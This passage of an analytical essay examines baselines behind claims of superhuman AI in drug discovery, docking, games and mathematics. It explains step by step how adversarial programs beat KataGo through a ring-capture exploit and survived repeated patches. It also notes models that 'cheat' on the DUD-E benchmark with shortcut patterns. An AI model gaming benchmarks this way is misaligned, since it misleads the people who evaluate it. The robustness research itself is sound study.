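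These three failures are weak evidence about AI, because most drugs fail. According to Endpoints News, 5 or 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval. At 10 percent, three drugs would all fail 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even if AI doubled the success rate to 20 percent, all three would fail about half the time. A related molecule from the same partnership, DSP-0038, was still in Sumitomo's pipeline in May 2026, according to Sumitomo Pharma's *Profiles of Major Products under Development* (2026).

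The failure of DSP-1181 doesn't refute the claim about speed, since chemists' projects also produce drugs that fail. But saving three and a half years is worth much less if the molecule doesn't help anyone.

### Do AI-discovered molecules succeed more often?

Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group estimated success rates across many projects in a 2024 study in *Drug Discovery Today*. They counted trial results for molecules from companies that specialise in AI. By December 2023, 24 of these molecules had completed phase I, and 21 of those had succeeded. Of the 10 that had completed phase II, 4 had succeeded.

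A news report, Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024), presented a comparison with a historical baseline as a contest between AI and people. The choice of historical baseline changes the result. Knowledge Portal, an online guide to research on medicines, summarises an older study that found much higher success rates for new drugs. The last column below multiplies the success rates of the two phases.

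| | Phase I | Phase II | Passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules | 87.5% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) | 35% |
| Historical rates in the BCG study | 40–65% | 30–40% | 12–26% |
| Historical rates in the older study | 80.7% | 57.7% | 47% |

AI-discovered molecules do about twice as well as average against the first historical baseline, but worse than average against the second. Most studies find a sharp drop in success at phase II and the older study does not, so the BCG baseline is probably closer to the truth. But if the real phase I success rate were 80.7 percent, 21 or more successes out of 24 would still happen by chance about three times in ten.

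The samples are also small. With 21 successes in 24 phase I trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 68 to 97 percent (95 percent confidence interval). Even the low end is above the BCG study's historical range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. For phase II, the interval runs from 12 to 74 percent, so AI could be much worse or much better than average.

Other differences between the two groups could explain the phase I result. Some AI companies look for new uses for existing drugs, and these "repurposed" molecules made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020. People have often already taken such drugs safely, so the drugs are more likely to pass a safety trial. Many other AI-discovered molecules act on well-understood targets, where chemists already know which side effects to avoid.

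Company size also matters. The older study found that smaller companies had higher success rates in phases I and II than large ones, and the BCG study covered only specialist AI companies. A small company with nothing else to develop may continue with a mediocre drug that a large one would drop. Andrew Hopkins, then head of Exscientia, told Endpoints News that he didn't want to run a company that "keeps pushing a program forward" because it has nothing else.

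A fairer comparison would match each AI-discovered molecule with one that chemists found for a similar target, at a similar company and in the same years, and would leave out repurposed drugs. More results would make this easier. According to a count from a 2026 cancer conference, reported by the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026), 117 AI-enabled treatments had entered human trials, 60 had completed phase I, and only eight had completed phase II. The BCG study had already counted ten phase II results in 2023, so the two counts must define AI-discovered treatments differently.

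### Rentosertib

The AI-designed drug furthest along in testing so far is rentosertib, Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Bienstock writes that Insilico took 18 months to go from finding the target to finishing the preclinical tests.

Insilico and its partners published phase II results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

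The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the two averages' margins of error overlap. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. A larger trial should give a clearer answer. IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that Insilico registered a phase III trial in July 2026, and that US regulators had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by then.

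Even a perfect phase III result wouldn't show that AI designs drugs better than chemists, because a placebo trial only tests whether rentosertib is better than no drug. If it is, the reason may be that TNIK is a good target, and a chemist's TNIK inhibitor might have worked just as well. To test whether AI designs better drugs, researchers would have to compare rentosertib with a molecule that chemists had made for TNIK with similar resources. Testing whether AI chooses better targets would require comparing its choices with those of experienced biologists over many diseases.

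Patients don't need either comparison. For them, the relevant baseline is the best existing treatment, and it doesn't matter who designed the new one.

### Docking with and without a known binding site

Researchers can compare software much more cheaply than drugs, and they have often found weak baselines in software comparisons. Docking programs predict how a molecule fits into a protein, and chemists use them to decide which molecules to make. A common test counts a prediction as correct if the atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

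Older docking programs try many positions for a molecule and estimate how strongly it would hold on in each one. Chemists normally give these programs the binding site, the pocket in the protein where the molecule attaches. DiffDock, a deep-learning program from 2022, searches the whole protein instead. Its developers reported that it got 38 percent of cases right, compared with 23 percent for the best older program. But in that comparison the older programs also had to search the whole protein, which their designers hadn't built them to do.

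Bienstock reports that four older programs all outperformed DiffDock when given the binding site. In the underlying study, Jain, Cleves and Walters (2024) found that two of them, Surflex-Dock and Glide, got 68 and 67 percent of cases right, compared with 45 percent for DiffDock. Surflex-Dock also outperformed DiffDock, by a smaller margin, when an automatic tool was used to find the site. Jain develops Surflex-Dock, so he had an interest in running it well, but a strong baseline has to be run by someone with that interest.

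The known-site comparison gives the older programs information that DiffDock doesn't use, but it is the right comparison for most drug projects because chemists usually know the site and have no reason to withhold it. It would be unfair in a test of which program can find an unknown site. Jain, Cleves and Walters also found that DiffDock's accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower on cases without a close match in its training data, so it would score below 45 percent on an unfamiliar protein.

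Another group tested whether the predictions were physically possible. Their software, PoseBusters, checks for faults such as overlapping atoms or bonds of the wrong length. They compared five deep-learning programs with two older ones and concluded that "no deep learning-based method yet outperforms classical docking tools".

That verdict is now out of date. In 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reported that AlphaFold 3, which predicts the protein and the attached molecule together, got about 76 percent of PoseBusters cases right. Vina, an older program, got about 52 percent even though it started from the protein's measured structure. This is a much stronger result than DiffDock's because Vina had better information than AlphaFold 3. Bienstock notes that AlphaFold 3 still sometimes produces the mirror image of the correct molecule or makes atoms overlap.

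Programs of this type also don't improve on everything. Walters used a newer program, Boltz-2, to rerun a difficult test involving molecules that bind at different sites on the same protein. The results were largely the same as before, with a few improvements.

Laboratory tests give the clearest comparison of how useful these predictions are. Bienstock describes a study in which researchers docked a library of molecules to two models of TAAR1, a protein in the brain. One model came from AlphaFold, and the other was a homology model, built from the known structure of a similar protein. The researchers then tested 30 molecules from the AlphaFold search and 32 from the homology model search. Of the AlphaFold molecules, 18 worked, a hit rate of 60 percent. The study found 25 working molecules in total, which leaves 7 for the homology model, a hit rate of 22 percent.

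A measured structure is a harder baseline to beat than a homology model. In a similar study of two other proteins, AlphaFold 2 models gave hit rates of 54 and 26 percent, while measured structures gave 51 and 23 percent. AlphaFold had a large lead over the homology model but roughly tied with the measured structures. Matching them is still very useful, since a chemist with a good enough prediction can start work before anyone has measured the protein's structure.

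### Genetic algorithms as a baseline

Docking programs judge molecules that already exist on a list. Programs such as GENTRL propose new ones, and their developers often compare them with other neural networks. A genetic algorithm is a simpler alternative that chemists were using long before deep learning:

1. Start with a collection of known molecules and score each one.
2. Combine pieces of two high-scoring molecules to make a new one.
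3. Make a small random change, such as swapping an atom or adding a ring.
4. Score the new molecules, keep the best and repeat.

In *Sample Efficiency Matters* (2022), Gao and colleagues compared 25 methods on 23 design tasks and allowed each method to score only 10,000 molecules per task. The limit matters because a method that needs a million scores is impractical if each score requires a long calculation. REINVENT, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, came first, and a genetic algorithm came second, ahead of many newer and more complicated methods. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato made a similar case in *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (2023) and proposed that reviewers should expect any new method to have a clear advantage over genetic algorithms.

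REINVENT's win shows that deep learning can beat a strong simple baseline under a matched budget. But the scores came from a computer formula. Ivanenkov and colleagues note that developers measure how varied and valid their molecules are, whereas medicinal chemists want to see molecules that someone has made and tested.

Computer tests can also measure the wrong skill. DUD-E, a popular benchmark, tests whether programs can separate molecules that bind to a protein from others that don't. Walters (2026), in *Practical Cheminformatics Index*, warns that AI models often "cheat" on it by recognising simple chemical patterns instead of learning how molecules and proteins interact. Such a model could beat an older docking program on DUD-E but be no help with a new protein.

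### What a direct contest would need

The closest thing to a contest between chemists and AI was a kind of Turing test by Bush and colleagues. *Accelerating discovery of bioactive ligands with pharmacophore-informed generative models* describes how they compared the ideas of three molecule-generating programs with those of medicinal chemists. One program, a neural network, struggled to match the chemists' designs or to propose molecules that chemists would accept. It was an early program, and the test measured whether its ideas looked sensible to chemists, even though sensible-looking molecules often don't work and strange ones might.

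A real contest between AI and chemists is difficult to run. Goldman, Kearnes and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Levels of Automated Chemical Design*, point out that chemists "cannot simply 'forget' everything they have learned", so the same team can't solve the same problem twice with different methods. Researchers can reset a program and run it again, but they would need several separate teams of chemists, because a contest against a single team would partly measure that team's skill.

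Both sides should also start with the same knowledge. If a program trains on every published inhibitor of a target, the chemists should have those publications and time to read them. A neutral organisation could choose the targets after the teams have signed up, and include some with no known inhibitors. That would have made the DDR1 result much more informative.

The contest would also have to limit how many molecules each side can make. Insilico averages about 70 per project, according to Bienstock, while Exscientia's first three drugs took between 163 and 500, so a limit of 100 would be realistic. The contest should cap the total cost too, because one molecule can take a chemist two days and another a month. After each batch, both sides would get their test results and could improve their designs, as they would in a normal project.

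A laboratory that doesn't know who designed each molecule could then test them all. Potency alone would be a poor criterion for choosing the winner, since a potent molecule may be toxic or break down in the liver within minutes. The organisers would need to publish their criteria in advance, including how they will judge novelty, so that neither side could pick the measure that favoured it after seeing the results.

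One target wouldn't be enough, either. Even if the AI produces the better molecule for 70 percent of targets, it would win nine or more in a ten-target contest only about 15 percent of the time. Reliably detecting an advantage of that size would take about 40 targets if the organisers counted only wins and losses. That means 8,000 molecules, at 100 per side for each target. Measuring how much better each winning molecule is could reduce the number of targets, but the contest would still be expensive.

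The result of a contest between AI and chemists would also depend on who chooses which molecules to make. Goldman and colleagues distinguish systems that only suggest ideas from systems that decide what to make. In one of their examples, a neural network proposed 1,000 molecules, and chemists inspected 49 of the highest-ranked ones and selected five to make, four of which worked. A contest that let chemists make this selection would compare chemists with AI to chemists without it. That comparison is more useful for most drug companies, because they already employ chemists and are deciding whether to give them the software.

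## Who were the opponents when game AI was called superhuman?

Games should be the easiest place to test whether AI is better than people, because they are easy to repeat and their rules determine who won, whereas a fair contest between AI and chemists would take thousands of molecules. But several famous claims relied on weak opponents or on conditions that favoured the program. Stronger tests later confirmed the claim in chess and weakened it for Atari games. In Go, they exposed a flaw that let an amateur beat a program far stronger than any professional.

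### An Atari tester with two hours of practice

In 2015, DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that their program DQN had reached "human-level control" on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. DQN learned 49 games by reinforcement learning, using only the screen image and the score. The human baseline was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Testers are employed to find faults in games, which takes different skills from scoring highly.

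A good score in one game may be a terrible one in another, so researchers convert scores to a common scale. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's score, "human" is the tester's score, and "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. A program that matches the tester's score gets 100 percent.

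In the game Asterix, random play earns 210 points and the tester earned 8,503, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still uses the tester as its reference. A 2019 program called Rainbow-IQN averaged 28,015 points, so its human-normalised score was

100 × (28,015 − 210) / (8,503 − 210) = 335 percent

That sounds superhuman, but the human record for Asterix is 1,000,000 points. With the record in place of the tester's score, the same program gets

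100 × (28,015 − 210) / (1,000,000 − 210) = 2.8 percent

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared programs with human world records in 58 games. On the usual scale, the median world record was about 4,400 percent, while the median for Rainbow, then a leading program, was about 200 percent. Their improved version, Rainbow-IQN, beat the record in four games, but in half of the games it got no more than about 3 percent of the way from random play to the record.

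Some of the gap came from time limits. Most earlier studies stopped each game after 30 minutes, whereas people had set their records over several hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow-IQN beat four records instead of one.

Developers also trained the programs on a different goal from the one researchers scored them on. To keep learning stable, they usually capped each reward at one point. In Bowling, this made a strike worth no more than a single pin, so the program learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

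### Are world records a fair baseline?

World records have the opposite problem from the tester's scores. A record is the best single game from an enormous number played by enthusiasts over decades, while the programs' scores in the 2019 study were averages over 100 games in a row. Even a record holder would usually score below 100 percent on the record scale. Comparing the programs' averages with those of several top players over 100 games each would be fairer, but it would take a lot of the players' time.

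The programs also get far more practice than the human tester. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, trained their program for the equivalent of 38 days of continuous play per game, more than 450 times as long as the tester practised. This was very little by the standards of the field, since a rival program had used 500 times as much data.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human tester on all 57 Atari games in the usual set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that such programs were still far from superhuman and recommended world records as the baseline. Fan and Xiao's program has since beaten 22 of those records, and *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) described one that beat 24.

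The choice of baseline still makes a large difference. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the 2023 program's average at 11,236 percent on the tester's scale, a figure inflated by a few games with huge scores, and 76.67 percent on the record scale. The program is superhuman in the strictest sense, beating the human record, on 24 of the 57 games.

These are specialised programs, trained on each game separately. General-purpose AI models that can read images do worse. In *AtariBench* (2026), specialised programs ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where the researchers could compare the two.

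### AlphaZero's rematch with Stockfish

In chess, people stopped being a useful baseline for the best programs long ago, so DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a program that volunteers had improved over many years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero had taught itself chess from only the rules within 24 hours and had "convincingly defeated a world-champion program". In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

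Chess programmers, including one of Stockfish's original authors, complained about the conditions of its match against AlphaZero. Each side had exactly one minute per move, even though Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it decide when to think longer. DeepMind ran Stockfish on 64 processor threads but gave it only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Stockfish also had no opening book, a library of good first moves that chess programs often use. The version of Stockfish was a year old, and AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised AI chips.

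A year later, DeepMind published a stronger test in *Science*.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time for each side | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

The complaints about the match conditions were reasonable, but AlphaZero also won separate matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

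The lead shrank from about 100 points to about 50 on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, as the score fell from 64 percent to 57 percent. Stockfish's better conditions may explain only part of the drop, because strong programs also draw more often when they have more time.

Outsiders couldn't rerun either match because DeepMind never released AlphaZero. But volunteers used the same method to build an open program, Leela Chess Zero, which beat a newer version of Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship in 2019. That is better evidence for the method than anything DeepMind could have published alone. However, Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020, and Stockfish has won most of the major championships since.

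### AlphaStar and the StarCraft camera

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, so players need to act quickly as well as plan well. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each.

AlphaStar could view all visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person sees one part at a time and has to keep moving the camera. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz, but it briefly exceeded 1,000 in battles, when speed mattered most. A person's fastest bursts also include many repeated clicks that do nothing, while AlphaStar could give every soldier a useful order.

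The opponents had other disadvantages. Wünsch had to play as Protoss, one of the game's three factions, although he competed professionally as Zerg. Both men also faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so a weakness they found in one game might be gone in the next.

In January 2019, Komincz won a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera. This fits the suspicion that AlphaStar's view of the map had helped it earlier, but one game can't prove that. The camera version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat him in December.

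DeepMind then built a more restricted version, which had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the public server and finished above 99.8 percent of active players with each of the three factions. DeepMind called this "Grandmaster level", after the game's top league. The description is accurate, but it is a weaker claim than "superhuman" because the best professionals are in the remaining 0.2 percent.

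### OpenAI Five and its 17 heroes

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. A better team would have been hard to find, so any weakness in the comparison didn't come from the choice of opponents.

OpenAI Five could play only a reduced version of the game, in which teams chose from 17 heroes instead of the full 117. This cut the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. Professionals spend years learning which heroes work well together and which ones counter an opponent's choice, and most of that knowledge was useless with the smaller pool. OpenAI Five had practised with that pool for the equivalent of thousands of years.

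The restriction on OpenAI Five's heroes was public, but later accounts often omit it. For example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) states that OpenAI Five "reached superhuman performance in Dota 2" but doesn't mention the restriction.

OpenAI next let anyone play against the program for a few days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams won more than once. Most of the public are much worse at Dota than OG, yet some of them beat the program when OG hadn't. A few wins in thousands of games could be luck, but open play also lets people try strange tactics and repeat the ones that work, which a professional team can't do in a match of two or three games.

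### Ten thousand hands of poker

Poker players can win for weeks through luck, so a good test needs many hands as well as strong opponents. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm addressed both needs when they tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

The researchers tested Pluribus, a poker AI, against 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at the game. Five professionals at a time played against Pluribus, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. The researchers divided $50,000 among the professionals based on how well they played, which gave them a reason to take the games seriously. Every player, including Pluribus, kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could learn each opponent's habits.

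Even 10,000 hands leave a lot of luck in the result. Brown and Sandholm reduced it with a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much a player should expect to win from a situation and subtracts the effect of good or bad cards. As an invented example, suppose a pair of aces earns an average of 600 chips more than a typical hand. If Pluribus is dealt aces and wins 700 chips, its adjusted win is only 100. The corrections average out to zero over many hands, so they make the results much less erratic without favouring either side. Brown and Sandholm estimated that they would have needed about ten times as many hands without AIVAT.

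After correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), which is a good profit for a professional. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so a program that only broke even would do this well about 3 percent of the time. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, even with the correction and the large number of hands, and a contest of a few hundred hands would have provided almost none.

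Pluribus played professionals under standard rules, and they had the right incentives and time to adapt. The test still covered only how they chose to play over 12 days, so it couldn't rule out a weakness that none of them found.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Go programs have been better than professionals since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. KataGo, a free program, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

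*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attempt to find KataGo's weaknesses by training another program, an adversary, to beat it. Most Go programs learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary was trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for winning.

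The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when the computer scoring rules used in the test gave the adversary the win. Go players objected that KataGo would have won under normal human scoring. The researchers then changed the setup to block this trick, and the next adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them completely. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and KataGo loses so many stones at once that it loses the game.

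Letting KataGo examine more possible continuations before each move doesn't reliably fix the mistake. The adversary could still win when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. The adversary isn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs beat it easily.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. He beat other leading Go programs the same way.

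### Average and worst-case superiority

Both facts about KataGo are true. It is much better than professionals against ordinary opponents, and it loses to an amateur who knows the pattern. "Superhuman" can refer to either of two measures:

average win rate = sum over opponents of (how often the program meets them × its win rate against them)

worst-case win rate = its win rate against the opponent that does best against it

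Suppose that one in 1,000 opponents knows the pattern, and that the program wins 5 percent of its games against those opponents and 99.9 percent against everyone else. Its average win rate is still 99.8 percent. If a newspaper then publishes the pattern and half of all opponents start using it, the average falls to about 52 percent, although the program has not changed.

So an average is a good guide only while the opponents stay the same. Relying on it may be safe for a program that teaches beginners, but not for one whose opponents gain by finding a weakness, such as a program that checks the work of other AI systems. One commenter in the forum thread *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* argues that if a program wins 95 percent of its games, the important question is whether an opponent can steer the game towards the other 5 percent. The thread's example is AlphaStar,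 which reportedly beat the champion Serral in a best-of-five match but lost to people who used tactics aimed at it.

One objection is that the Go test was unfair to KataGo. Nobody can make a fixed copy of a Go professional and train against it for millions of games. If someone could, they might find ways to beat professionals reliably too. The test therefore compares KataGo's worst case with a person's ordinary play, and it doesn't show that professionals are better at Go.

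But the weakness is still a practical problem for KataGo. A professional who lost an enormous group this way would be unlikely to let it happen again, while an unchanged copy of KataGo will repeat the mistake in the next game. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) notes that humans can easily handle the positions involved. Anyone who relied on KataGo's average strength would not know that it could fail at something so simple.

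KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from these attacks to KataGo's training. The original adversary stopped working well, but the researchers trained it further and it learned new versions of the ring. One of these new attacks won 65 percent of games against the repaired KataGo of December 2023. The developer also added positions from that attack, but a third adversary won 56 percent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

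The repairs helped, since 56 percent is well below the original 97. They may also have reduced the number of tricks that work. But the researchers also tried other defences, including a different type of neural network, and newly trained adversaries beat them all. Researchers are still studying such blind spots. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that would lose against relative newcomers but easily defeat a Go AI.

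### A Stratego champion with a reason to win

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. Two AI systems, DeepNash in 2022 and Ataraxos in 2025, have been tested at Stratego against very different opponents.

DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, a Stratego website where it won 42 of 50 games. The DeepNash paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), claimed "human-expert level", but The Decoder reported that DeepNash "reliably beats human professionals".

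In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue that these opponents were far from the top level. Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues built a rival system, so they benefit if people think less of DeepNash, but results from the 2023 world championship support their argument. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games there and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

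Sokota and colleagues recruited Pim Niemeijer to play against their own program, Ataraxos. He had won four world championships and had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. They paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They spread the 20 games over three weeks so he could rest and prepare. They also told him that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to his play, so any trick he found would keep working.

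Ataraxos won 15 games against Pim Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two were equally good, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches, assuming the games were independent. They weren't quite independent, because Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next, but that should have helped him. Anyone can replay all 20 games on AtaraxosAI's website *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

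One player could have a style that suits the program. To check, Sokota and colleagues let visitors to the 2025 world championship play against Ataraxos, and it won 38 of 40 games. They also built a version for Barrage Stratego, a faster game with eight pieces per side, and tested it on three of the top four players. Niemeijer, who is ranked first in that game too, lost the first series of 50 games 26 to 21, with 3 draws, and the second 31 to 14, with 5 draws. By the second series he knew better how the program played, but the researchers had also made it stronger by letting it search ahead before each move.

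This is much better evidence than there was for DeepNash, and it supports the claim that Ataraxos is better than the best human players in ordinary games. It is weaker evidence about how Ataraxos would do in the worst case, against an opponent trained to exploit it. Niemeijer looked for weaknesses by himself for 20 games, while the adversary that beat KataGo practised against a fixed copy and exposed a problem that years of games against strong humans hadn't. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, which should make it easier to train an adversary against Ataraxos.

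### Two months on a public ladder

Researchers can also test a program over hundreds of games against whoever happens to play it. Straka and colleagues did this with Generals.io, an online war game in which players can see only the area around their own territory. Each player makes one move every half second, so a program can't win by making more moves than a person, as AlphaStar may have done. It still has the advantage that it never hesitates or clicks on the wrong square.

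The program played on the game's public ladder for two months and was first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 82 percent of its 1,069 games against people, and 70 percent against those with the highest ratings. Straka and colleagues say they call the program superhuman on the basis of these results and its records against the two strongest humans, which makes their claim unusually easy to check.

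One of those two players, known as Mithraaaa, had 256 games to find a weakness in the program and still lost 189 to 67. The other, shimatetsu, lost 32 to 18, which is weaker evidence that the program was better. If the two were equally matched, the program would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time.

Both players won far more often than any human would against a top chess program. Luck is part of the reason, because players don't know where the opponent starts, but the program's lead was also not large by every measure. Straka and colleagues recalculated the ladder's ratings in six ways. The program came first each time, but in the least favourable calculation there was an 11 percent chance that another regular player was at least as good.

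Generals.io also had far fewer players than chess. During those two months, 14,616 people played ranked games of it, whereas millions play chess and can study centuries of recorded games. The best player in a small community may be well below what people could achieve if more of them took the game seriously. In *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant that hides most of the opponent's pieces. They tested it against players including the world's best, but being the best at this variant also means less because few people play it.

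## When can a design be judged without a human baseline?

Some designs can be judged without a human baseline because anyone can check directly that they do what their makers claim. This isn't true of a game program, whose apparent strength depends on its opponents. When a design can be checked directly, the strength of human competitors doesn't affect whether the result is correct. It matters only for whether the result is new, which depends on the prior art, meaning the human results that already existed when the AI result came out.

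### Two counterexamples from 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by choosing a different distance in the grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if one is 1 step across and 8 steps up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up, because 1 + 64 and 16 + 49 both equal 65. Counting all directions, a point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance, so shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs. Other distances give even more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

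OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model replaced the grid with points from richer number systems. Its construction keeps the size limit on the points fixed and moves to larger and larger systems. The obvious approach is to pick one system and take more and more points from it. In a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Sawin explains that this only reproduces Erdős's old result, whichever system one picks, so trying it gives no reason to think other systems might help.

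The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Suppose a formula built from additions and multiplications turns three numbers into three others. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the formula stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that all inputs must then give different outputs, so the formula is reversible.

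In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's Claude Fable model. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the formula in full. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs produce the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of its three parts is

2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the input (0, 0, −1/4), this is 0. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. Checking the other two parts takes a few more lines. Tao notes that the check is very quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula. The conjecture remains open for formulas with two inputs.

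Checking the unit distance result takes more work because it requires reading a proof. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The translation assumes two earlier published theorems without proving them. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) provides a computer-checked proof that covers every number of inputs from three upwards.

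### Why a famous open problem is a strong baseline

People had been trying to solve the unit distance problem for 80 years, which provides a human baseline for OpenAI's model even though nobody ran a contest between it and a team of mathematicians. They worked under better conditions than any experiment could offer. They could use whatever tools they liked, they knew exactly what would count as a solution, and Erdős offered a prize that eventually reached $500. Noga Alon, a leading specialist, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. A company can't weaken this baseline by recruiting the wrong people or giving them too little time.

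The baseline is weaker than 80 years of effort suggests, though, because most of that effort probably went into proving Erdős right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists what a person would have needed in order to find the counterexample:

- a lot of time to spend on the problem
- a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed
- faith that other number systems were worth exploring
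- enough knowledge of a specialised branch of number theory to finish the job

Few people met all four conditions. Tim Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample, without success.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody can test this now, because the experts have seen the answer. If she is right, the model surpassed mathematicians' previous work on the problem, but a well-chosen team asked the right question could have matched it. The model's result is still an achievement, since nobody had assembled such a team in 80 years.

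A single success also doesn't show how often a model fails. Wood points out that the result leaves out all the times AI has produced a false proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5 percent, in another project that May. Selective reporting can't make a correct proof wrong, but it can mislead people about how reliable the system is.

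### Solved problems that looked open

The fact that a problem has stayed open for decades is a good baseline only if people tried to solve it. Erdős posed thousands of problems, and many of them attracted little attention. For these, "open" may just mean that nobody has found the solution in the literature.

On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student working with a friend, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 333. He believed a language model had, for the first time, solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

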